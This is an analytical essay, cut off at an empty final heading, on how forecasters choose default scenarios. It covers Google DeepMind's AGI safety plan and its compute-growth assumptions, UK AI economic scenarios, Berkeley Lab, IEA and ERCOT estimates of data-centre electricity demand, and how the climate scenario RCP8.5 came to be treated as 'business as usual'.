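AI developers need assumptions about the future to decide which dangers to prepare for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The plan considers a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and sets out five assumptions about how such a system might arise. It defends some as probably true and adopts others because being unprepared would be dangerous.

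They argue at greatest length that AI will continue to be built mainly the way it is now, by using more computing power and data with algorithms that learn and search. They have to answer the objections that this approach will stall and that a different one will replace it.

Google DeepMind answers the first objection by citing research which found that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, faster than mobile phone adoption or solar installation grew at their peaks. The researchers looked at power, chips, data and the time that signals need to pass through a model, and expected none of them to prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. It is less certain that companies will pay for such a run. Google DeepMind points out that wages and other payments for labour make up more than half of the world's economic output,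 so the reward for automating work could be enormous. It considers it strongly supported that compute, data and better algorithms drove past progress, but claims only "reasonable support" for the view that further improvements in all three will keep producing meaningful gains.

In response to the second objection, they argue that rival approaches would have to compete with existing data centres, trained engineers and investors who are already seeing returns. They know of no alternative that comes close, but concede that this does not settle the question.

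The paper's case is partly practical. It says that safety measures could not be designed without some model of how AI will be built, and that it uses a five-year horizon partly because planning further ahead is hard. If progress stalled, much of the research it proposes would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers that research addresses. If a new approach to building AI replaced the current one, many of the paper's plans would no longer be appropriate. The consequences of being wrong are therefore a reason to prepare for continued progress even if it is uncertain. The same reasoning would not work for an electricity company, because a stall might leave it with power stations that nobody needs.

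The paper also assumes that AI will keep improving after it reaches the level of the best humans. It cites systems that have already passed that level in narrow fields such as chess, where the best programs had a rating of 3,643 in 2024 and the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. AI systems have also become more general, so the paper expects them to pass the best humans in more fields. Its last argument, that a search found no principled reason for progress to end at human level, is weaker, and the paper itself calls this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

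They do not forecast when AGI will arrive. They assume only that the date is uncertain and that AGI before the end of the decade is plausible. As support, they cite how much published estimates vary and how quickly forecasters revise them. One researcher moved her median date for AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution from 2052 to 2040 within two years. The median survey estimate for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

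Because AGI might come soon, Google DeepMind's paper concentrates on measures that developers can add to current systems at any time and leaves out slower foundational research. That is a sensible response to a danger that may arrive early, but a reader who saw only the measures could easily think that Google DeepMind had predicted AGI by 2030.

The paper also treats accelerating progress as plausible enough to plan for, without claiming that it is likelier than a slowdown. AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI systems, which would then do the research faster. Progress speeds up if a given percentage improvement in AI software leads to a larger percentage increase in the output of the next round of research, and it slows down if the increase is smaller.

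Their fifth assumption is that capability will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. This lets them postpone work on some risks, including those specific to superintelligence, because they expect warning signs to appear first. But the assumption ties capability to the resources that go into AI rather than to time. If AI speeds up research, developers could go through many small steps in a few months. They recognise this problem and propose using AI to speed up safety research as well.

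Google DeepMind plans for fast AI progress overall, but assumes slower progress in particular abilities when it decides what to leave for later. It does not directly address the risk that a model's goals might drift while it reasons, because it judged that models in 2025 were far too weak at learning during use for this to happen. It also sets aside the possibility that AI systems will edit their own parameters, and expects them to improve AI by doing the same kind of research as humans.

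The company's safety team had not replaced the plan by summer 2026. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call it "the best place to read our overarching vision", but add that the team now focuses more on putting safety measures into production.

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 research report from the same company about what might follow AGI, estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year. It multiplies a 1.5-fold annual gain in computing power per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in investment and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, then rounds the product down from 11.25. The evidence in the 2025 safety plan implies almost the same rate. Fourfold growth in training compute, combined with algorithms that halve the compute needed every eight months, gives about 11-fold growth a year.

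The later report calls tenfold annual growth in effective compute a conservative figure. With the sixfold efficiency gain it also cites, growth would be about 22-fold a year. Over a decade, tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, and 22-fold growth by more than 20 trillion. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore start from a trajectory that is steep by any historical standard but near the low end of published estimates.

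They add a case that none of the scenario sets isolates, in which the best models stop improving but become much cheaper to run. If better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Many more people could then afford what only the richest companies can do now, and an assessment would miss this if it assumed that nothing changes after capabilities plateau.

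### Economic assumptions

The second British edition explains the economics of its scenarios in an annex, using earlier technologies as a guide to how fast firms will adopt AI. In Slow Burn, adoption is as gradual as electrification in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier it resembles the spread of the internet in the early 2000s, and in Augmented Growth the spread of smartphones in the 2010s. The annex identifies no precedent fast enough for Transformation Economy or Take-Off.

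In these scenarios, more capable AI does not always bring more growth. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both assume that AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the first, the economy booms because AI makes workers more productive and wages rise. In the second, British growth falls because firms replace workers, people who lose their jobs spend less, and much of the profit goes to AI companies abroad. The government also collects less tax on wages and pays more in benefits. In Take-Off, job losses are even greater, but the economy grows rapidly because investment and spending by the wealthy keep demand up.

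A forecast of public finances therefore needs more than an assumption of advanced AI. It also has to specify whether AI assists or replaces workers, where the profits go and who spends them. The British annex gives no growth rates for its scenarios, and its descriptions sometimes differ from those in the rest of the document. The economic uplift in the Open Frontier scenario is "modest" in the summary but "considerable" in the annex. The office says government economists are working on more detailed modelling.

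The fast scenarios also depend on conditions outside AI research. They assume that AI becomes much cheaper than human labour, that Britain keeps its access to foreign models and that neither regulation nor a public backlash gets in the way.

### Defaults by field

Not every assessment uses a fast scenario as its default. The public scenario sets have no formally preferred future, and the developer's safety plan gives more weight to fast progress mainly because of the plan's purpose.

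| Field | Source | Starting point | Slowest case it considers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International policy analysis | Hobbs and colleagues | Four scenarios side by side | Plateau near the level of October 2025 |
| Scientific assessment | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The same four, with figures mostly for continuing trends | The same plateau |
| UK policy testing | Government Office for Science | Five scenarios side by side | Slowdown after 2028, above the level of 2026 |
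| UK scenario economics | Government Office for Science | Five combinations of adoption, productivity and demand | Adoption at the pace of electrification |
| Developer safety planning | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Current methods keep working; AGI before 2030 is possible | A wall, which would reduce the need for the plan |
| Long-range AI research | *From AGI to ASI* | Effective compute grows tenfold a year | The best models stop improving but become cheaper |

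AI systems have already overtaken the slowest scenarios in the OECD set and the first British edition, years before 2030. That is a good reason not to use either as a cautious default, but it does not show that the fastest scenarios are right. AI systems can prove a scenario too slow at any time by overtaking it, but a scenario that is too fast can look possible until shortly before its date. The first errors to be found will therefore nearly always be in scenarios that were too slow.

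## High-growth assumptions in forecasts of AI's electricity use

Growth in computing power is a poor guide to how much electricity rapid AI progress would need. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centres used only 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that those focused on AI used 50% more. Electricity use grows more slowly partly because new chips do more work per unit of energy. Forecasters therefore count either the equipment that manufacturers expect to ship or the data centres that developers ask to connect to the grid, and the two counts can lead to very different totals.

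### From chips to electricity

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Energy, estimates data centers' electricity use by counting equipment. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) start from market researchers' figures for past and expected shipments of chips and servers. They add each year's shipments to the stock and remove servers that have reached the end of their assumed life, which is five years for AI servers.

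The next step is to estimate how much power a server draws on average. This is well below its rated power, the maximum on the specification sheet, because servers spend much of the year idle:

average power = rated power × [utilisation × operating share + (1 − utilisation) × idle share]

Utilisation is how busy a server is over the year, as a share of its maximum. The operating share is the fraction of rated power it draws when working, and the idle share is the fraction it draws when waiting. Annual electricity use is then

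electricity = number of servers × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues expect AI facilities to have a PUE of 1.136 in 2030, so cooling and other overheads would add about 14% to the computing equipment's energy use.

They expect the United States to have nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030. About 20% of those servers' power will go to training, at 80% utilisation. The rest will go to inference, at only 20%, because companies need enough servers for their busiest hours. Average utilisation is therefore 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. Suppose the average server has a rated power of 5.5 kilowatts (kW) and draws 80% of it when working and 20% when idle. Its average power is

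5.5 × (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2) = 5.5 × 0.392 ≈ 2.16 kW

Over a year, 19 million such servers use about 359 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 359 billion kilowatt-hours. Cooling and overheads bring the total to 408 TWh. The 5.5 kW and the 80% operating share are illustrative, but the result for the servers alone is close to the 357 TWh that Smith and colleagues' figures imply. The table changes one assumption at a time.

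| Change | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 408 TWh | |
| Servers last four years, so 16 million are in use | 343 TWh | −16% |
| 15% fewer servers | 347 TWh | −15% |
| Training utilisation of 85% | 414 TWh | +2% |
| Inference utilisation of 30% | 458 TWh | +12% |
| Idle servers draw 30% of rated power | 478 TWh | +17% |
| Idle servers draw 50% of rated power | 620 TWh | +52% |
| All servers draw rated power all year | 1,040 TWh | +155% |

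The last row shows the result of multiplying rated power by the hours in a year without accounting for utilisation. For American AI servers alone, that figure would exceed the IEA's central projection for all data centres worldwide in 2030.

Idle power has a large effect because inference servers spend so much time waiting. Measurements support a figure of 20%. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that the share could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly, but a hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed the 20% figure. Utilisation is also uncertain. The previous edition of the laboratory's report assumed 40% for inference, which would add 24% to the example. Several experts said that was too high, but nobody has supplied data that would settle the question.

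Of the four single changes that Smith and colleagues tested in their full model, raising idle power and inference utilisation together had the largest effect, adding 133 TWh to the national total. But they changed shipments by only 15%, and forecasts of shipments can differ by much more. The IEA's 2025 report used a broadly similar method and forecast about 430 TWh for US data centres in 2030, against the laboratory's 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 200 TWh to assumptions about shipments, so the number of servers seems to matter more than idle power and utilisation in explaining why the two forecasts differ.

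The number of chips alone is also a poor guide to electricity demand. In recent editions of its forecast, one market research firm cut expected AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised expected revenue, because it expected companies to buy fewer but larger and more powerful chips. An analyst who updated the number of chips but not the power each one uses would have concluded that electricity demand was falling sharply.

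### The Berkeley Lab and IEA scenarios

Berkeley Lab's reference case has data centres using 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. Changing one assumption at a time gives a range of 578 to 782 TWh. Setting every uncertain assumption to its lowest or highest value gives 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3%. Smith and colleagues assign no probabilities to these cases, but they consider it unlikely that all the assumptions would reach their extremes together.

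The wider range is therefore a stress test of the model rather than a confidence interval. All the cases assume that current industry trends continue, and Smith and colleagues leave out technical breakthroughs, changes in market conditions and shortages of grid power. For example, if investors stopped funding AI data centres in 2028, electricity use could fall below the bottom of the range.

The IEA projects that global electricity use by data centres will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. The central projection for 2030 was almost the same in the 2025 edition, at 945 TWh. That edition also set out four cases for 2035, and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives results for three of them. In the Base Case, use reaches around 1,200 TWh that year.

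| IEA case | Main assumption | World use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems | More than 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Industry's near-term plans, within supply limits | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, but more efficient equipment and software | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption and local bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

The IEA doesn't give numerical probabilities either, so readers can't tell whether Lift-Off has a 5% or a 25% chance. Its 2026 update does report that shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that rapid adoption of energy-intensive uses could push demand above the earlier cases after 2030.

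Berkeley Lab's US figure is hard to reconcile with the IEA's global one. Together they imply that the United States will account for 68% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2030, whereas the IEA's own figures give it about 45%. EPRI, a research institute that works with electricity companies, has moved towards Berkeley Lab's higher US figure. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a range for US demand in 2030 that is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios.

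Which figure later documents quote seems to depend on whether the forecast includes a central one. Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition gave only a range of 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028. Reuters' *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) opened with "as much as 12%", and the trade publication RTO Insider also put 12% in its headline. The 2026 edition added a reference case, and Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, led with its 11.8% and then gave the range. Marshall's account is fairer, although leading with a reference case can make it look like a forecast. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) went further and said the IEA's Base Case "will" happen.

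The laboratory's new reference case for 2028 is 464 TWh, a fifth below the 580 TWh at the top of the 2024 range.

Estimates of past use also need updating. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, quoted the laboratory's earlier estimate of 176 TWh for 2023. Five months later, Smith and colleagues estimated use in 2024 at 192 TWh, up 14% from the year before, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023.

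### High forecasts that failed, and growth that was real

Some earlier forecasts of computing's electricity use were wrong by far more than this. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that it was reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within a decade. They assumed that a typical computer and its peripherals needed about 1,000 watts, several times the true figure. Jonathan Koomey, then at Berkeley Lab, and his colleagues checked the calculation and found that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high.

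The predicted rise did not happen. Even in 2024, data centres used only 4.7% of US electricity. That figure omits home computers and other devices, which the 1999 estimate included, but adding them would not bring it close to half.

In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, who worked at Huawei, published a forecast of electricity use to 2030. In their worst case, communication technology would use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. Data centres would use about 8,000 TWh in the worst case, 3,000 in the expected case and 1,100 in the best case. The worst case spread widely because it was striking. The IEA's current central projection for data centres in 2030 is lower than even the best case.

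Forecasts like these went wrong largely because demand for data compounds for years, so a small error in the assumed rate of efficiency gains grows very large. In 2020, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the world's data centres used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, although they did more than six times as much computing. Operators had bought more efficient servers, run more work on each one and moved much of that work to large facilities that needed less cooling.

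That pattern has not held since AI servers became common. The IEA estimates that global data-centre electricity use grew by about 12% a year in the five years to 2024, reaching 415 TWh, and by 17% in 2025. In the United States, Smith and colleagues calculate that growth rose from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, though the 2025 figure is partly a projection. There were almost no AI servers with specialised chips in 2018, but there were 4.2 million by 2024, out of about 31 million servers in total.

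According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But total consumption has still risen, because people are using AI far more and some newer uses, such as generating video or having an AI agent carry out a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A forecaster in 2026 who dismissed a high forecast only because earlier high forecasts had proved wrong would be ignoring several years of growth.

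These recent totals are estimated from equipment and company data, because nobody meters all data centres together. The growth is too large to be the result of estimation error, but it has been slower than some expected. US use in 2024 was at the low end of the range that Berkeley Lab published that December.

### How Texas discounts requests for connection

Grid operators also have lists of projects asking to connect, and the totals are very large. Smith and colleagues' reference case implies that US data centres will draw an average of 74 gigawatts (GW) in 2030. Data centres typically use only about half of the capacity of their grid connections, so they would need about 148 GW of connections nationwide. In June 2026, the main grid operator in Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had more than 450 GW of requests from large users, mostly data centres (ERCOT, 2026).

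Many of these projects will never be built. Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026) describes speculators who joined the queue without financing or approvals, since they only had to fill in a form. Developers may also apply in several places for one data centre and build wherever they can get power first, so adding up the requests counts the same project more than once.

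For its 2025 forecast, ERCOT reduced the requests using its own records. Grid companies had divided them into projects with signed contracts and financial commitments, and projects without a contract that an executive had vouched for in an "officer letter". ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) applied three adjustments:

- It delayed every project by 180 days, the average delay for projects due in 2022 to 2024.
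- It cut data centres, except cryptocurrency mines, to 49.8% of the power requested. Data centres due in those years had reached an average peak of 49.8% of what they asked for.
- It cut projects with only an officer letter to 55.4%, because that share of such projects due in 2024 had been connected and switched on.

For a request of 1,000 megawatts (MW), or 1 GW, the adjustments work out as follows.

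| Project | Calculation | Demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Factory with a contract | 1,000 | 1,000 MW |
| Factory with an officer letter | 1,000 × 0.554 | 554 MW |
| Data centre with a contract | 1,000 × 0.498 | 498 MW |
| Data centre with an officer letter | 1,000 × 0.498 × 0.554 | 276 MW |

This is a simple way to weight an unweighted list. The 55.4% serves as a probability that a project will be built, based on the record of similar projects. The 49.8% is a separate estimate of how much power a data centre will use once it is running. A planner who called the first factor a "50% discount" and left out the second, thinking it was already included, would forecast nearly twice as much demand from data centres with officer letters as one who applied both. Past completion rates also account for duplicate applications without anyone having to identify them, because the copies that developers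 abandon count as projects not built. This adjustment is reliable only if the share of duplicates stays the same.

The factors have weaknesses that matter more as the queue grows. The 55.4% factor is based on a single year and on the number of projects rather than their megawatts, so it will be too high if large projects fail more often than small ones. The 49.8% factor could be too low, because operators fill data centres with servers gradually and some sites may not have reached their eventual peak. ERCOT also assumed that every project with a contract would be built.

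Weighting gives an average but little indication of how far the outcome could differ from it. For ten data centres of 1,000 MW each, all with officer letters, the expected demand is about 2,760 MW. If the projects' outcomes were independent, there would be roughly an 80% chance of developers building between four and seven of them, for a demand of about 2,000 to 3,500 MW. But a fall in AI investment could stop most of them at once, and a boom could lead developers to build nearly all of them. Planners who treat the projects as independent will be far too confident in the average.

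In 2026, the size of the queue inflated ERCOT's forecast. Preliminary figures, based on information from grid companies, showed peak demand reaching 278,003 MW in 2029 and 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record at the time. ERCOT called the forecast "not a prediction of what will be built". Its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state regulator two ways to lower the forecast. The first was to apply the share of computing projects due by March 2026 that had started up by then. The second, which ERCOT recommended, was to count only projects mature enough to pass the first stage of a new group review called Batch Zero.

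The regulator chose Batch Zero in June. A historical rate is based on actual outcomes, but most of the projects behind it began before the present rush. Under Batch Zero, ERCOT reviews evidence for each current project, such as its land and financing, though a project that passes may still be cancelled. ERCOT had expected a little over 100 GW to qualify, but by September it had accepted 362 projects totaling 191.8 GW and excluded 373 totaling more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The accepted requests alone came to about twice the state's record demand, and disputes could still change the total.

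By then, the governor had ordered an audit of data-centre projects. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains that ERCOT stopped classifying the projects until it had checked documents such as leases and permits. This delayed the adjusted forecast that the regulator had expected in August.

*ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, had meanwhile given state senators a much lower figure for 2032, about 175,000 MW. Large projects made up more than 250,000 MW of the preliminary forecast for that year, leaving about 118,000 MW for everything else. As a rough comparison, applying the 2025 factors would reduce the total to about 242,000 MW if all the large projects were data centres with contracts, or about 187,000 MW if they all had only officer letters. Vegas's figure is lower than both, which suggests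 that ERCOT expected a smaller share of the queue to materialise than its earlier experience implied.

Actual demand in summer 2026 gives an early check. The grid companies' submissions implied a peak of more than 112,000 MW, while ERCOT's own projection was 90,500 to 98,000 MW, according to Utility Dive. On 22 July, demand reached 91,308 MW, a record but near the bottom of ERCOT's range. DiGangi (2026) reports in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* that average weekly peaks stayed above the 2023 record for six weeks. Still, one hot summer cannot test a forecast for 2032, when most of the disputed projects would be running.

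### Who pays for a wrong forecast

If a forecast is too high, companies may build power stations and transmission lines that nobody needs. In Texas, private generating companies carry most of the risk of an unneeded power station, but customers pay for transmission lines through their bills. Where a regulated utility also owns the power stations, households and businesses can end up paying for both. Governments can shift that cost to data centres by charging them for the capacity they request, whether or not they use it, which also discourages speculative requests. The IEA leaves the choice to policymakers but recommends electricity tariffs that share the costs of new equipment fairly.

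If a forecast is too low, data centres are built before there is enough electricity to run them. A data centre can be running within two or three years, while major grid projects usually take longer. The shortage raises prices for other customers and, in the worst case, leads to blackouts. A grid operator can prevent blackouts by making new data centres wait, in which case AI companies and their customers bear more of the cost. Where a grid has spare capacity, however, the IEA notes that new customers can lower prices because more users share the fixed costs.

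Planners also lose time while they argue about the forecast. In KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*, Texas regulator Courtney Hjaltman said "every decision that we make" depends on the forecast's accuracy. With no usable forecast in the first half of 2026, regulators let ERCOT skip its May report on whether the state would have enough generating capacity. They also let ERCOT drop that year's regional transmission plan and assign the staff to the Batch Zero study.

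## How one scenario in a set becomes the planning default

Planners who cannot wait for an agreed forecast often work from one scenario in a published set. The first to do so usually have a good reason, but others may adopt the same scenario without that reason. Typically, researchers publish several scenarios without probabilities, and one of them acquires a label such as "baseline" or "business as usual". Analysts who need a baseline select that one, and later studies cite their work. Eventually, few readers have seen the original warning that the scenario was not a forecast.

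The climate scenario RCP8.5 went through all these steps between 2011, when researchers published it, and 2026, when they replaced it. AI scenarios are much newer. The British health department's study has gone through the early steps, and its published account still gives the reason for choosing the scenario.

### How researchers built RCP8.5

After the IPCC's 2007 report, climate modellers wanted to replace a set of scenarios from the late 1990s. They needed new ones by 2010 for the next IPCC report, according to *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019). The usual process was too slow. Energy researchers first described how population, incomes and technology might develop, then calculated the resulting emissions, which climate modellers used as their starting point.

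This time the researchers started with four levels of *radiative forcing* in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. The scenarios, called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), were named after these levels. Other teams would work out matching social and economic stories in the meantime.

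The designers wanted the four levels to span the published literature and to differ clearly from one another. About nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy had lower forcing than RCP8.5. The designers called it a high scenario and wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four.

Leaving out likelihoods had a precedent in climate research. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) describes a debate among IPCC scientists in the late 1990s. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, argued that policy analysts needed probabilities and would otherwise have to work out implicit ones themselves. His opponents thought that nobody could judge likelihoods a century ahead, and they won. The set published in 2000 emphasised four scenarios, partly so that there would be no middle one for users to take as the most likely, but users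 could still pick the highest.

The social and economic stories for the RCPs appeared in 2017, about five years late, when researchers had already been using RCP8.5 for six years. In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) calls this gap a "plausibility vacuum", because until then researchers had no shared way to check whether any realistic society would follow the path. Only one of the five stories could produce a forcing of 8.5 W/m², and it needed about 6.5 times as much coal use in 2100 as in the 2010s. Pielke has criticised the use of RCP8.5 for most of a decade, and many of the figures on how widely researchers used it are his.

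### How it became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs that came from a model run without climate policy, so it was the obvious baseline for researchers comparing worlds with and without such policy. But each RCP came from a different model, with its own assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 was partly a difference between models, so it could not measure the effect of policy. Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan for the RCPs, warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three.

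Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, introduced it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning one at the high end of the possible futures without climate policy. Hundreds of later papers kept "business as usual" but dropped "high-emission". Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

Chris Field, who had co-chaired part of the IPCC's fifth assessment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in 2021 that calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" remained "100% accurate", as Pielke (2026) notes in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*. By "business as usual" they meant continued reliance on fossil fuels with no climate policies, which RCP8.5 does describe. But many readers take the phrase to mean what will probably happen if nobody changes course. In that sense the label was wrong from the start, because most no-policy scenarios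 had lower emissions. The IPCC agreed with the critics in 2022. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, a University of Hamburg blog post, quotes its conclusion that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring risk but that nobody should present them as business as usual.

### Why modellers chose it

Climate modellers also had technical reasons to prefer RCP8.5. The climate varies naturally, and so do simulations of it, which makes small effects hard to detect. If a region's average rainfall can differ by 10% from one decade to the next by chance, a single simulation may not reveal a 5% change caused by a scenario, but a 30% change would be obvious. The stronger scenario has a better *signal-to-noise ratio*. This matters because climate models need so much computing power that modelling centres can run only a few scenarios.

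RCP8.5 also became the default because it resembled the top scenarios of earlier IPCC reports, so researchers could compare new results with old ones. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario from each of three successive generations through the same simple climate model, which projected 4.6°C, 4.9°C and 4.6°C of warming by 2100.

For these purposes it hardly matters whether emissions will ever be that high, but it matters a great deal to an engineer deciding the height of a flood barrier. In *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, Pielke and Ritchie (2020) argue that this clash of needs partly explains why researchers confused exploratory scenarios with those suited to policy. Pielke suspects that publicity also contributed, since RCP8.5 gave the most striking results, which appealed to journals, press offices and reporters.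 That is plausible but hard to measure, and he and Ritchie see no need to assume bad faith.

### How the caveat disappeared

Using Google Scholar, Pielke and Ritchie counted almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or about 14 a day. Pielke later counted about 7,500 from the start of 2025 to May 2026, or about 15 a day.

Researchers had received several warnings by then. In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters, a Norwegian climate researcher, urged colleagues in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, because doing so might lead to poor planning. Readers discussed the passage in the comments on RealClimate's *BAU wow wow* (2020). The IPCC's sixth assessment then described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. These warnings do not seem to have reduced the number of papers using the worst case.

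The counts do not measure how many of those papers misused the scenario. Many may have presented RCP8.5 as a worst case, as its designers intended, and a search also finds papers that criticise it.

Official assessments also relied heavily on RCP8.5. According to Pielke, it accounted for about a third of all mentions of RCPs in the IPCC's fifth assessment and nearly 60% in its special report on the oceans and ice. Equal attention to the four scenarios would have given it 25%. Its share was more than half in the US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment, which treated RCP8.5 as the reference and RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy, a comparison Moss and colleagues had warned against.

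The scenario also spread into government and finance. Pielke and Ritchie report that the US government used IPCC scenarios to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Consultancies and start-ups sold companies predictions based on the RCPs, and financial regulators told banks and insurers to run climate stress tests that drew on the same research. A bank's risk manager might then be four or five documents away from the designers' caveat. Peters said in 2019 that even among modellers, only a "vanishingly small number" still understood why the scenarios had been developed.

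### How likely RCP8.5 was

Researchers had not designed the published scenarios to be equally likely, so RCP8.5's place near the 90th percentile does not mean that the world had a 10% chance of exceeding it. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that probability directly in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*. They took 10,000 emissions trajectories based on experts' judgments about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output, and ran each through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings, which gave about ten million simulations.

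| Forcing above | In 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.5% | 7% | 20% |
| 7.0 | 7% | 22% | 32% |
| 6.0 | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 4.5 | 68% | 65% | 62% |

Only 3 of the 10,000 trajectories had higher carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, the 2017 successor to RCP8.5. The chance of exceeding the scenario's forcing was about 18 times as high, largely because warming can cause soils, oceans and wetlands to absorb less carbon or release more greenhouse gas. The world could therefore reach the forcing in RCP8.5 without burning as much coal as the scenario assumes.

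Other estimates were higher. Energy experts surveyed around 2019 gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. A study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. These figures answer somewhat different questions, but the gaps between them show that the 0.5% depends heavily on whose judgments and which model are used.

McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) note in *Factcheck* that when RCP8.5 came out in 2011, global emissions had risen 30% in a decade and coal use nearly 50%. Emissions stayed close to the RCP8.5 path until the early 2010s. Then their growth slowed, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

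### The 2026 replacement

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) presented seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions. Their new High scenario assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies. In a simple climate model, it leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

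The most optimistic paths were also dropped, because emissions had not fallen in the 2020s as those paths required. Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, quotes Detlef van Vuuren as saying that this leaves the world in a much worse situation than 15 years ago.

RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) describes the replacement as routine, since every round of modelling gets new scenarios that start from more recent data. Pielke sees it as an overdue admission that RCP8.5 was implausible. Hausfather's figures partly support both views. He estimates that SSP5-8.5 produces about 1.7°C more warming than current policies would. He attributes about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress on emissions, and the remaining 1°C to an old baseline that was never particularly likely. Eos, a science magazine, reports that Hausfather, Peters and Piers Forster, a British climate scientist,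 also say RCP8.5 was never particularly likely.

The confusion had political consequences. In May 2025, a White House executive order listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. A year later, President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission and had not created the scenario, and the scenario's designers had never offered it as a prediction. But after years of seeing it called "business as usual", many people could easily have believed that a forecast had failed.

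Every scenario in the new set includes climate policy, and each is named for its level of emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, though they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. They also warn users not to treat the Medium scenario, which extends the policies of 2025, as the most likely one. Users may do so anyway, because Medium sits near the middle of the range and its designers recommend it as a benchmark for measuring policy changes. Medium is probably the most likely next default.

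Organisations that use older scenarios will take time to adopt newer ones. PBL's *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026), from the Dutch environmental planning agency, calls the country's existing climate scenarios a robust basis for adaptation decisions. Researchers will re-evaluate them in the coming years, using the next IPCC reports.

### When a severe scenario is the right choice

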